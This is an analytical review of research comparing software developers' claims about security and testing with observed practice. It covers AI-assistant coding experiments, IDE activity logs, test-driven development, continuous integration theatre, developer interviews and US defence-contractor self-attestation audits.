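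Newer experiments have not reproduced the finding that AI assistants make code less secure. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) assigned 159 freelancers to work without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version, and told all of them to pay attention to security. The researchers scored each working program from 0 to 5, giving one point for each common weakness it avoided. The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but the differences were not statistically significant.

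The largest apparent benefit of using Gemini was in password storage. About 40 percent of the freelancers without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17 to 20 percent of those with Gemini. The rate without AI was close to that in the Bonn study, where 38 percent stored passwords insecurely despite a request for security.

Jost and colleagues also tested whether confidence predicts secure code. They gave participants a standard questionnaire on how capable they felt of developing secure software and compared the answers with the security scores, allowing for experience, workload and the AI tool. Each one-standard-deviation increase in confidence multiplied the odds of avoiding a weakness by 0.92 (confidence interval 0.78 to 1.09).

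This null result is more informative than most because, even at the top of that interval, being one standard deviation more confident would raise a programmer's chance of avoiding a weakness only from 40 percent to about 42 percent. People who reported some security experience scored slightly lower than those who reported none (1.95 and 2.20), though this difference could be due to chance. Years of programming experience predicted better scores, but only weakly, with a correlation of 0.2. Feeling capable of writing secure code is not the same as caring about it, but if that feeling predicts so little about performance on a task that takes a couple of hours, a general sense of being careful probably doesn't predict much more.

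Developers remain overconfident about the security of their code when they use AI assistants. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers write two Java programs, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. One program had to connect securely to a server, and the other had to read a Gmail inbox with the user's permission. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security. None of their solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot, yet 63 to 77 percent of the developers, depending on the task and the tool, agreed that they had solved the task securely.

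In only 11 of 88 self-assessments did developers acknowledge that their solution was insecure. Three of these came from developers using Copilot and eight from developers working without it. The difference was in the direction expected from the 2022 experiment but was not significant. The standard was strict, since one omission was enough to fail, and every program for the server connection lacked a check that the server's certificate matched its name. The study shows that developers considerably overstated the security of their solutions, but it can't measure whether confidence predicts security, because none of the solutions were secure.

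Asking for security helped in this study too, but only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised it with Copilot. Mousavi and colleagues later reopened 38 of the chat sessions and asked Copilot to review the code against security best practices. It then corrected 13 of 14 cases of an unsafe or unspecified encryption standard, but missed several of the faults in the Gmail programs. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which combines interviews with observed coding sessions, also reports that assistants leave security incomplete unless the engineer asks for it.

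The Copilot in this experiment ran on GPT-4o, and today's models are far stronger, so neither of the 2026 experiments is a good guide to how secure AI-written code is now. The findings about confidence should remain valid for longer, because developers who worked without any AI also believed their insecure code was secure. A better model wouldn't change that belief, though the code might actually be secure more often.

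### Trying to change the self-image

All of these studies compare people who already differ in confidence or in what they claim, so they can't show whether changing a programmer's self-image would change her behavior. Software researchers and social psychologists from the Open University, Lancaster University and elsewhere ran an experiment that came close to testing this.

Rauf, Lopez and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of developers' perspectives on their engagement with security in code*, recruited 124 freelancers for an online experiment. They asked some to list things they do as individuals and others to list things they do as members of the developer community, while a control group did neither. They expected people who thought of themselves as part of a community to worry more about harming it and so pay more attention to security. Each participant then reviewed two pieces of code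 with known weaknesses, without being told to look for them, and the researchers scored how many each participant noticed or fixed.

The three groups' scores did not differ significantly. But the exercise had failed to change how participants saw themselves, so the experiment can't show whether changing their self-image would change their behaviour. On a seven-point scale of identification with other developers, the community group averaged 5.6 and the other two groups 5.9. The sample was also small. Across Webb and Sheeran's experiments on intentions, behaviour changed by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. A study needs about 120 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and this one had about 40 in each. Feeling like a member of the developer community is also quite different from seeing oneself as careful about safety.

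The freelancers paid more attention to security than the Bonn results might suggest. Without prompting, 44 percent explicitly mentioned it, and 56 percent noticed or fixed at least one weakness. Reviewing someone else's code encourages people to look for faults more than writing a registration page does, and Rauf and colleagues gave credit for any recognised weakness, including ones that participants fixed for other reasons. Only 31 percent received any credit for the two weaknesses planted in the code. Whether most developers "think about security" evidently depends a good deal on how researchers ask them and what they count.

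Professional codes of ethics are a more familiar attempt to shape how engineers see their duties. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computing professionals. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. For each of 11 dilemmas, participants could choose between two actions or say they were unsure. About half read a short version of the code, described as the backbone of the company's culture. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

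The code made no statistically significant difference in any dilemma, among either students or professionals. But the experiment could have missed a useful effect, because with about 50 professionals in each group, it had a good chance of detecting only differences of roughly 27 percentage points or more. In one dilemma about intellectual property, 71 percent of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50 percent of those who didn't, but the difference was not significant after the correction for testing 11 dilemmas.

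The study also compared a detailed ethical message with a brief one, so we don't know how people would have answered without either. The participants only said what they would do. If a code of ethics can't change even the answers in a questionnaire, it seems unlikely to change much of what developers do under a deadline, but that is an extrapolation.

People can endorse ethics in general and still be willing to act unethically in a specific case. Of the 105 professionals, 100 said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation. For another dilemma, modelled on Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests, the response counts imply that 42 of them were willing to write software that evades a test.

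Nineteen of the 63 students recognised the Volkswagen case, and none of those 19 would have written the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of notorious cases may work better than giving them a code of ethics. This is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not randomly assign which students knew about the case, and students who follow such news may already have been more wary.

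## What activity logs show about testing

Experiments show how programmers handle a set task, but researchers have to record developers doing their own jobs to learn how they work in an ordinary month. The field study of testing by Beller and colleagues is probably the most detailed attempt to compare such records with what developers say.

The researchers recorded the activity of 2,443 software engineers in 118 countries between September 2014 and March 2017, covering about 161 working years and 3,508 projects. The engineers used four programming environments, which are applications for writing, running and debugging code. For Eclipse, IntelliJ and Android Studio, the researchers wrote a plugin called WatchDog that recorded work on Java code. When registering a project, users could choose to answer a survey about whether and how they tested it and what share of their time they spent on tests.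 The 55 Visual Studio users had a different plugin without a survey, so the comparisons between survey answers and logs exclude them.

### Estimated and logged testing time

WatchDog divided each developer's work into intervals of reading or typing. An interval began when the developer switched to a file and ended when they left it for another file or application, or after 16 seconds without activity. A file counted as a test if it used a testing framework or had "test" in its name or folder, a rule that probably overcounted test files. Testing time was the share of reading and typing time spent on test files. Waiting for tests to run didn't count, but half of the runs finished within half a second.

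On average across projects, developers estimated that they spent 49 percent of their time on tests, but the logs showed 28 percent. The logged figure depends on the averaging method. A small minority of users produced most of the data, so the researchers also built a normalised sample of 88 random sessions from each of the 181 most active users, which gave 26 percent. Pooling everyone's hours, which gives heavy users more weight, yields only 11 percent.

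The results also differed greatly between programming environments:

| Environment | Estimated share of time on tests | Logged share | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse | 44% | 27% | +17 |
| IntelliJ | 36% | 38% | −2.2 |
| Android Studio | 27% | 51% | −23.4 |

The overall estimate of 49 percent can't be an average of 44, 36 and 27, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the higher figure includes projects with too little logged activity for a comparison. The 17-point error among Eclipse users, who made up about 90 percent of the participants, is probably a better measure of the overstatement than the 21-point gap between the two headline numbers. *When, How, and Why Developers (Do Not) Test in Their IDEs* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2015), the first version of the study, found an average error of 14 points per project among 416 Eclipse users.

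The IntelliJ users' average estimate of how much they tested was accurate only because large overestimates and large underestimates cancelled out. Individual errors ranged from about −40 to +50 points, with no cluster around zero. A company that surveyed these developers would get the right average but could still be badly wrong about most of its projects.

The paper doesn't report the correlation that would show whether the estimates at least have predictive power, and the spread of the errors isn't enough to work it out. If the estimates and the logged shares vary equally widely, the correlation is

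r = 1 − s² / 2σ²

where s is the standard deviation of the errors and σ is the standard deviation of the estimates and of the logged shares. Errors spread evenly from −40 to +50 points would have a standard deviation of about 26. If σ is 30 points, r is then 0.62, and the estimates rank projects fairly well. If σ is 20 points, r is only 0.16.

The only hint in the published figures is discouraging, because across the three environments, the groups that gave higher estimates tested less. But this compares only three averages, and the Android Studio figure comes from 20 projects and the IntelliJ figure from 67. A pattern between groups also may not hold among the people within them.

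Some of the estimates may not have been carefully considered. Developers answered by moving a slider that started at 50 percent, and the median answer was exactly 50. They had to move the slider before they could continue, but some may have moved it only a little. Half is also a rule of thumb that Fred Brooks popularised in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*. Because developers answered when they registered a project, some probably reported what they planned to do rather than what they had been doing. The overstatement could therefore reflect both poor self-knowledge and plans that developers didn't carry out.

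### Projects that should have had tests

Developers also reported in the survey whether their projects had unit tests written with JUnit, the standard Java framework. The logs showed the developer reading, changing or running such a test in only 43 percent of the projects reported to have them. The figure was 73 percent in the normalised sample, so much of the apparent overstatement came from developers the plugin had observed too briefly.

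The remaining 27 percent are harder to explain, since these developers contributed at least 88 sessions each. They may still have been telling the truth when they said "this project has unit tests", because a colleague could have written the tests and a server could run them without the developer ever opening one.

Developers seldom ran tests in their programming environment. In projects with runnable tests, they ran at least one in only 8 percent of sessions, though they averaged 15 runs in those sessions. The plugins missed tests that developers ran from the command line or left to a server, which particularly affects this result. For example, developers of Eclipse's own user interface send their changes to a server for testing, because running those tests locally would make their computers unusable until the tests finished. The omission affects the estimates of testing time less, because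 they cover reading and writing tests, which developers mostly do in the programming environment even if the tests run elsewhere.

Other features of the study probably made developers look more diligent than they are. The participants volunteered, and the researchers had advertised WatchDog as a way for developers to learn about their own testing, which would attract people who cared about it. WatchDog also showed users statistics on their testing, and such feedback can change behaviour. In *Improving Testing Behavior by Gamifying IntelliJ* (Straubinger and Fraser, 2024), 49 participants were given a Java programming task, and those rewarded with trophies for testing wrote more tests and ran them more often. But WatchDog offered no trophies, and only 192 of its 2,200 Eclipse users ever opened the statistics view inside the program, so the feedback probably had little effect on the field study.

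### Test-driven development

Test-driven development means writing a test that fails and then writing the code that makes it pass. It is a good case for comparing claims with logs, because it prescribes a definite order of actions. Beller and colleagues described that order as a pattern:

1. The developer runs the existing test, and it passes.
2. She changes the test to describe the new behaviour.
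3. She runs it again, and it fails.
4. She changes the program until the test passes.

The developer may then tidy the code, as long as the tests still pass. The researchers searched each session's sequence of typing and test runs for this pattern. They also searched for a more lenient version, because developers often skip a run whose result is obvious and often have to write a little of the program before a new test will run.

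The strict pattern matched 43 developers (1.7 percent), and the lenient one matched 136 (5.6 percent), 16 of whom followed it for more than a fifth of their work. Developers said they used test-driven development in 574 projects, but the logs showed it in 47 of them (8 percent). The paper's discussion section lists this share as 12 percent, which may be left over from the 2015 version, where the count was 12 of 93.

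This discrepancy is much larger than the one for testing time. Claiming to use test-driven development may also have been a weak predictor of using it. The paper doesn't report how often the practice appeared in projects whose developers never claimed it, but 5.6 percent of all developers practised it at least once, which is not far below 8 percent. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a share of developers and the second is a share of projects.

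Test-driven development also appears to be rare in public code repositories. In *Analyzing The Effects of Test Driven Development In GitHub*, Borle, Feghhi and colleagues examined all 256,572 Java repositories in a 2015 archive of GitHub and found test files in 41,301 (16 percent). They matched each test file to the program file with the most similar name and checked which the developers had added first. In 1,991 repositories, developers had added every test before or at the same time as the code it tested, and the tests used more than 90 percent of the program's classes, the units that make up Java code. Those repositories were 0.8 percent of the total and 4.8 percent of those with tests.

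Most of these repositories were tiny. Even after Borle and colleagues discarded the smallest, the median repository had nine saved changes and 82 lines of code. GitHub holds a lot of homework and abandoned experiments, so the low rates don't describe professional software in particular.

The order in which files are uploaded is also an imperfect record of how people worked. Someone who writes the program first but uploads it together with the test will appear to have followed the method, while someone who writes the test first but uploads it later will appear not to have. WatchDog avoided this problem by recording the typing itself, but it depended on volunteers, which repository data does not.

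Neither result shows that the developers were careless. Borle and colleagues compared repositories that more or less followed test-driven development with others of similar size that had some tests, and found almost no significant differences in measures such as the number of bug fixes. A developer who writes good tests after the code may well produce equally safe software. Her logs are evidence of a gap between what she says and what she does only if she says she writes the tests first.

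### Continuous integration theatre

Teams can also adopt the tools of a careful practice without the habits that make it work. In continuous integration, everyone on a team merges their changes into a shared version at least daily, and a server builds and tests the program after each change. The team is supposed to fix a broken build at once. Turning on the automated service takes little more than adding a configuration file, which anyone can see in a public project. Practitioners use the term "continuous integration theatre" for teams that have the service but not the habits.

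*Continuous Integration Theater* (Felidré, Furtado and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,270 open-source projects that used Travis CI, then the most popular continuous integration service. Sixty percent of the projects merged changes infrequently, and 85 percent had at least one build that stayed broken for more than four days.

Both rates are weaker evidence of poor practice than they seem, because the researchers took their thresholds from the sample. "Infrequent" meant fewer than 2.36 changes per weekday, the sample's average. A few very busy projects can raise an average so much that most projects fall below it, even if they all merge daily. The four-day limit was set at the length that a quarter of all broken builds exceeded. If every broken build had a one in four chance of lasting that long, a project with seven broken builds would have an 87 percent chance of at least one that did (1 −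 0.75⁷). The researchers acknowledge that such thresholds can produce self-evident conclusions, and explain that no accepted standard existed.

The study's other results are mixed. Test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run, averaged 79 percent, but only 51 projects had usable data, and all of them had chosen to track coverage. One had coverage of 4 percent. The smallest projects left builds broken for about 20 days on average, compared with one or two days in large ones. Builds were mostly fast, and only 43 of 261 projects had any that took longer than ten minutes. *Monitoring Continuous Integration Practices in Industry* (2025) incorrectly cites the study as finding that most projects had builds that long.

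An earlier study by Vasilescu and colleagues, which Felidré and colleagues cite, provides better evidence of testing for show. Of more than 200 active GitHub projects, 92 percent had configured Travis CI, but 45 percent of those had no recorded builds, so a configuration file alone was a poor sign that a project used the service.

Using an online continuous integration service does not by itself show that a project practises continuous integration, but researchers have often treated it as evidence. *The Effects of Continuous Integration on Software Development* (2021), a systematic review, found that it was the most common criterion for identifying the practice, appearing in 45.5 percent of the studies. Teams may make the same mistake about themselves. *On the Need to Monitor Continuous Integration Practices* (2024) describes continuous integration theatre as an illusion that the team itself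 can hold, and reports that the services offer little built-in help for monitoring the practice. A team that never sees how long its builds stay broken can sincerely believe that it fixes them promptly.

### Reviewing code that AI wrote

These logs and repositories all predate AI coding assistants. Developers now accept a lot of code that they didn't write, so a program's safety depends more on how they check that code. Three surveys asked about this. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people who develop software with AI, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers who work with coding agents, which carry out whole tasks on their own. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) classified about 500 descriptions in which scientists explained how they had checked AI-written code.

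| Survey | Read the code | Use automated tests | Ask another person to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* | 25% (every line) | 27% | 21% |
| *From Delegation to Action Approval* | 56% (the changes) | 38% | 21% |
| *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* | 19% | 3% | 2% |

The scientists described their checks in their own words, so some may have run tests without mentioning it. The most common check among them, at 53 percent, was running the code to see whether it worked.

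In these answers, developers claim only modest care. Most of them did not claim to use automated tests on AI-written code, and 69 percent of those in *From Delegation to Action Approval* agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with it. All but one of the 116 respondents in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* had accepted AI-written code that was later found to contain a subtle bug. People who want to look good have little reason to understate their care, so these developers are probably no more careful than they report, although an agent may run tests that its user doesn't count as her own.

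None of the three surveys checked respondents' answers against logs. Many developers could not check their own answers this way, since only 20 percent of those who worked with agents said they logged or audited what the agents did.

Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, compared developers' perceptions with activity logs, though for working habits in general rather than for testing. They analysed two years of activity in programming environments from 400 developers who used AI and 400 who did not. The AI users came to write and delete much more code, and to switch between tasks more often. Another 62 developers who used AI said in a survey that they had become more productive but had noticed little change in how they edited code or switched tasks. Because the logs and the survey covered different people, the study can show that average perceptions missed a change,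 but not whether developers who noticed more change had changed more.

A smaller experiment compared statements and behaviour in the same people. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which ones, so that some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without. They measured how long participants' eyes rested on a passage and how far their eyes jumped between resting points, since shorter jumps suggest closer reading.

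Many participants said afterwards that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. They had spent longer on it, up to 60 percent longer for one complex 25-line passage, but the length of their eye movements did not change. Khojah and colleagues conclude that the participants gave the labelled code more time but not closer scrutiny. Another 20 participants said the label had not changed how they reviewed, but they also tended to give the labelled passages some extra attention.

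The first group's account may be more accurate than this conclusion suggests. Reviewing a difficult passage thoroughly can mean spending longer on it, and the length of eye movements is an indirect measure of care. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not count how many each participant found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time improved the reviews.

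## What engineers say keeps them from safer practice

Researchers have to ask developers why they skip tests, because an activity log can show that a developer skipped a test but not whether she forgot, ran out of time or expected a colleague to do it. Most studies of developers' reasons concern security, so they are less informative about other kinds of testing. Participants may also choose the reasons that make them look best.

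Assal and Chiasson (2018), in *Security in the Software Development Lifecycle*, interviewed 13 North American developers about 15 teams, since two also described a previous employer. The researchers rated how much attention each team paid to security at six stages of its work, from design to final testing. Six teams considered security at most stages. The other nine, which the researchers call "security inattentive", barely considered or ignored it.

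### The developer and the workplace

Developers' ratings of their own security knowledge were a poor guide to what their teams did. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average works out at 3.7 for the attentive teams and 3.4 for the inattentive ones, though with so few teams a real difference could easily go unnoticed. One developer who rated herself 4 worked in a team that ignored security at every stage. When she asked her managers about it, they told her "Security is not something we focus on right now". Another, who rated himself 2, worked for the smallest company in the study, and his team attended to security at four of the six stages.

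One man described both a team that was attentive to security and one that was not. *Software security in practice* (Assal, Morkonda and colleagues, 2025), a second analysis of the same 13 interviews, gives more of his account. His previous company had a council of in-house experts who checked any design that might affect security. In his current team nobody ran code scanners, which search a program for known kinds of vulnerability, and he had decided not to either: "I know I'm certainly not going to." He may have changed between jobs, or may remember the old one too kindly, but he is the only developer in the study who compared the two kinds of workplace.

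A much larger survey by Ryan, Roedig and Stol (2023), *Measuring Secure Coding Practice and Culture*, supports the same conclusion. They received 1,100 responses from programmers in 59 countries and based their main results on 962 of those responses. Respondents reported which of 12 common security activities, such as scanning code or hiring outsiders to attack the software, took place at their workplace. The researchers then correlated the number of activities with other answers.

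| Answer | Correlation with number of activities |
|---|---|
| My team gives security a high priority | 0.48 |
| My employer or team supports me in coding securely | 0.46 |
| I would probably get funding for a paid security tool | 0.27 |
| I would raise a security concern | 0.25 |
| I would ask for permission to use a free security tool | 0.15 |
| I would probably get that permission | 0.11 |
| I would install a free security tool without asking | −0.08 |

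Support and priority correlated more strongly with security activity than respondents' own initiative did. Part of the difference is an artefact, because 96 percent said they would probably raise a concern, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. As in many of the safety-climate studies, the same person also reported both variables in each correlation.

The security activities that developers report may not make their software safer. Ryan and colleagues describe an earlier study that surveyed 335 Android developers and scanned one app from each for three kinds of security flaw. Apps whose developers claimed to use security techniques were no safer than the others. The researchers thought limitations of the scanning tools might have distorted the result. The comparison may also favor apps without cryptography, since they can't contain cryptographic mistakes.

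### Whether developers lack motivation

Only two of the Cork respondents said that security is unimportant, yet 55 percent spent less than two hours a week on it, including nearly 20 percent who spent none. Some of them may need little time because tools do the work, and one objected that any work that improves quality also improves security.

For *Think secure from the beginning*, Assal and Chiasson (2019) surveyed 123 developers in Canada and the United States and concluded that developers are motivated but poorly supported. The six most popular reasons for caring about security were all internal, such as concern for users, and financial reward came last. Respondents rejected most of the 29 suggested reasons for putting security off. They most often accepted the lack of a formal process, followed by not knowing of tools that could check their code.

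The evidence that respondents were motivated is weaker than it seems, because the question began "I care about security because...". Someone who didn't care could say so only by disagreeing with every reason listed. The list of obstacles also let respondents present themselves favorably, and the statement they accepted least was that they resisted security tasks. However, they also admitted not knowing about the tools, which is unflattering, so they were not simply blaming their employers.

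Thirty-three of the engineers said that security was important to their team, that they were satisfied with how the team handled it, and that the team's software was probably vulnerable. Fifteen of the 33 also reported a shortage of knowledge, tools, time, money or staff. They may have felt that they were doing their best in the circumstances, and so could sincerely see themselves as careful while expecting the product to have security holes. The other 18 reported no such shortage and may just have been realistic, since no one can prove that a complex program is secure.

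The 2025 paper describes developers' motivation less favorably than the survey does. It arranges their motives on a scale from outside pressure, such as fear of an audit, to personal interest, such as pride in faultless code. It also gives three reasons developers lack motivation: they feel unable to deal with security, they see no value in it, or they refuse to change how they work.

Employers can cause some of this lack of motivation. One web engineer had taken a course on web security and tried several tools, but he never used them on his own code because it wasn't a priority. He said he could "get away with" security bugs, whereas ordinary bugs were his responsibility. It is hard to say whether he lacked motivation or support, since he might well have cared more if his employer had held him responsible for security bugs.

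Assal and colleagues expect internally motivated developers to write more secure code, but they base this on psychological theory and what participants said, and did not examine any code. Outside pressure worked in one case from their interviews. The web engineer said his previous team tested for security only because it expected an outside audit.

### When developers who care stop acting on it

Lopez, Sharp and colleagues observed and interviewed developers at two British software firms over two and a half years for *Security Responses in Software Development*, a study in which 23 developers took part. They found that neither a sense of duty nor an interest in security guaranteed that a developer would actively work on it.

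One developer had learned a lot about vulnerabilities in a previous job, where the team had to run a scanner. After a recent promotion, the developer had less time and said "I am not looking for these holes or problems", but was happy to fix any that turned up. Another had built a highly secure system for a financial client who let him build it as he chose. His newer clients preferred existing products, and he was thinking of moving into other technologies. A survey of attitudes might have counted both as committed to security.

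Individual engineers' care made a difference when the danger was concrete and the fix was small. At one firm, a tester experimenting in the browser out of curiosity found a flaw that exposed clients' data, and the team bypassed its normal process to fix it. Larger improvements needed approval from senior managers, whom one developer tried to persuade with examples of how big companies handled security.

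During the observations, two developers spent about three hours adding logging features to comply with European data protection law, and neither mentioned security or privacy. They may have seen the work as an ordinary programming task, and they might never have mentioned it in an interview. Two firms are too few to show how common any of this is, and larger companies had recently bought both, which changed how much say the developers had.

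### AI assistants and the first prompt

*From Preventive to Reactive* examines whether AI coding assistants change when engineers think about security. The researchers interviewed 15 professional engineers, then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants chose to build a feature for editing user profiles, set up a new project or fix a bug that mixed up users' files. The instructions didn't mention security, although the interview had just covered it.

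None of the 14 asked for security in their first prompt, according to most of the paper, though one passage puts the number who left it out at 12. Only two found security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the generated code accepted whatever user ID it received, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. After finishing the task, the other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included a kind of attack he hadn't considered. The two differed in seniority and in when they started using AI, but two cases are too few to show what predicts success.

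The researchers conclude that assistants lead engineers to think about security when they review code instead of when they write it, so they react to faults rather than prevent them. An engineer describes in the prompt what the program should do and leaves security for the review, when time may be short. One participant agreed that this had happened to him: "security considerations take a backseat in my head."

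This is plausible, but the study can't establish it, because nobody did the tasks without AI. The evidence for a change is what engineers remember about their earlier habits. Programmers in the Bonn password experiments had no AI assistants, and they also tended to ignore security unless someone asked for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro is well behind current models, which may add more protections without being asked.

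Leaving security out of the first prompt isn't necessarily careless if the engineer checks the result properly, but most participants in these sessions didn't. One was satisfied with the output but said he wouldn't be "in actual job life". He may be right, but the Bonn students made a similar excuse, and the freelancer study did little to support it. Several participants had devised their own precautions, such as stopping the agent from changing files, without guidance from their employers.

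### Reasons and excuses

Most of the explanations in these studies allow a developer to go on seeing herself as careful.

| Explanation | Does it leave the self-image intact? |
|---|---|
| Security is someone else's job | Yes, if she believes they do it |
| There is no time, plan or authority | Yes, she would do more if she could |
| The client didn't ask for it | Yes, if being careful means meeting the request |
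| Nobody would attack this software | Yes, she sees no danger to guard against |
| The framework or the tests take care of it | Yes, she has delegated the work |
| Nobody will blame me | Hardly, since it implies she would act if they did |
| I have become lazy or lost interest | No |

Explanations that let engineers keep seeing themselves as committed to safety also make the best excuses. Admissions such as the web engineer's are more credible because he had little to gain from making them. For the other explanations, it helps to look for facts that would differ depending on whether they are true.

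Developers who leave security to others may be equally sincere but have products that are not equally safe, because the others don't always do the work. Assal and Chiasson rated three of the nine inattentive teams as considering security properly in final testing, four as doing so inconsistently and two as not doing so at all. One developer who left security to the testers therefore seems to have had good reason to, but the web engineer's team relied on a single operations engineer, who tested for security "whenever he decides".

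Lack of resources can't be the whole explanation either. The team at the smallest company in the interviews did much better than one at a far larger company. In the 2019 survey, developers at companies with fewer than 500 staff complained more about competing priorities and missing plans, but Assal and Chiasson found no evidence that they devoted a smaller share of their effort to security. Deadlines seem to affect what some developers release. Seven respondents who had shipped vulnerable code said that when they are short of time, they add a way to switch off a feature remotely if someone attacks it.

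The belief that nobody would attack may be a reasonable judgement about risk. All but one of the survey respondents who said security was unimportant to their team also said their software was not an interesting target. But some developers had apparently never checked. In one interviewed team, a new tester tried to break the product and found a serious hole. The developers then began guarding against similar attacks, and the testers began looking for them. This suggests the team had honestly underestimated the danger, since people who were only making excuses would have had less reason to change.

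Trust in tools is harder to assess because it can be correct for a bad reason. One developer in an attentive team assumed that the company's tests must cover security, since otherwise "our company would have lots of problems". He was probably right, but he would have concluded the same at a company that had avoided problems by luck.

Who takes part also affects the results. The advertisement for the 2018 interviews did not mention security, which should have limited the number of enthusiasts. Ryan and colleagues told people they needn't be interested in security, but their survey was openly security-related and respondents chose to take part. They also publicised it partly through a conference talk. If people who care about security are more likely to answer, such surveys will underestimate how many developers are indifferent. They can still show what gets in the way of developers who care,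 but not how much unsafe practice would disappear if employers removed those obstacles.

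## Security audits of organisations that declared themselves compliant

Many organisations must formally declare that they meet a security standard, which is known as self-attestation. An outsider may later inspect them, whereas engineers who answer a researcher's survey rarely expect anyone to check their answers. US defence contractors are the best-documented case, because the government relied on their declarations for years and then sent inspectors to check some contractors against the same standard.

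### The standard and the score

About 200,000 companies supply the US Department of Defense, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Many store sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical data with a military use. Their contracts require them to protect it with 110 security controls from a standard published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The controls include letting only authorised people into a system and scanning it for vulnerabilities.

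Since late 2020, new contracts have also required a score. Under the method in DoD (2020), a contractor starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each missing control, depending on how much harm the omission could do. The possible deductions add up to 313, so the lowest score is −203.

Suppose a contractor has every control except the ten that government assessors most often found unmet. Henderson and Spence (2022) list these ten for contractors in *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*. Suppose also that the contractor has started on two of them, encryption and multifactor authentication (logging in with something more than a password, such as a code from a device).

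| Missing or incomplete control | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Encryption (in use, but the software lacks government validation) | 3 |
| Multifactor authentication (only for remote users and administrators) | 3 |
| Finding and correcting system flaws | 5 |
| Scanning for vulnerabilities | 5 |
| Reviewing and analysing activity logs | 5 |
| Keeping a record of how systems are set up | 5 |
| Assessing risk periodically | 3 |
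| Three smaller controls on logging and incident response | 3 |

The contractor loses 32 points and scores 78. With no encryption or multifactor authentication at all, it would score 74.

Only encryption and multifactor authentication earn credit when incomplete, so a contractor that credits itself for other unfinished work will report too high a score, even if it means to be honest. A low score also doesn't always mean poor security. Validated encryption, which came first on the assessors' list, requires both an approved encryption method and government testing of the particular software, so a contractor can use an approved method and still fail the requirement.

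DoD assigns "Low" confidence to scores that contractors calculate themselves. It assigns medium confidence when its own staff review the contractor's written security plan, and high confidence when they check that the controls exist and work. A contractor that scores below 110 must have a plan for closing the gaps, but it has made a false declaration only if it claimed controls that it didn't have.

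### What the inspectors found

In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked for an audit of how well contractors were protecting sensitive information. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) began with a nonstatistical sample of 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen dropped out because their contract had expired, they held no sensitive information or they kept it on government systems. The auditors assessed the other nine and one more that they had inspected before. For one of these ten, the report discusses only a security incident, so its findings on controls cover nine contractors.

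| Deficiency | Contractors, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Inadequate locking after inactivity or failed logins | 8 |
| No enforced multifactor authentication | 7 |
| Weak passwords allowed | 7 |
| Vulnerabilities not dealt with in time | 6 |
| Sensitive information unprotected on removable media | 6 |
| System activity not reported or reviewed | 3 |
| Access not limited to what people's duties required | 3 |

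The auditors also found several other problems, such as poor physical security, at one or two contractors each. The count of contractors with multifactor authentication problems may be too low, since the detailed findings show that all nine lacked it on at least some machines.

All nine had contracts that required the full standard, so these were gaps between commitment and practice. But nine companies are weak evidence about all 12,075. Even if the auditors had drawn them at random, seven out of nine would be consistent with a true rate from 40 to 97 percent. Some of the findings on passwords and locking depend on how strictly one reads the standard. The auditors wanted passwords of at least 15 characters and a lock after 15 minutes of inactivity, but the office of DoD's chief information officer objected that it had no power to demand either.

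The audit is more conclusive about the government's own conduct. DoD's contracting offices had no process for verifying that contractors met the standard before or after awarding a contract. They did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information. A contractor could therefore promise all 110 controls and implement far fewer without expecting DoD to find out.

Later audits found similar problems. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) covered ten academic and research contractors. Four did not enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords, and five did not adequately protect sensitive information on removable media. Contracting officers had again not checked whether the contractors complied. These rates are lower than in 2019, but the contractors were of a different kind, so the difference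 isn't evidence of improvement. The same office's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023), which summarises five audits, reports that 24 recommendations about oversight were still open in October 2023, some after four years.

The inspector general's auditors tested only the controls they considered especially important. A separate assessment centre within DoD checks contractors against the whole standard, and its results are the closest thing to an official comparison of self-scores with inspections. In Federal News Network's *CMMC early adopter program to further spur vendor cyber actions*, John Ellis, an official at the agency that runs the centre, said that only about 25 percent of some 300 contractors had all 110 controls when the centre assessed them. About 20,000 companies had by then posted scores in the government's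 database, which Ellis said showed the opposite, with "an awful lot of scores that are very, very, very high".

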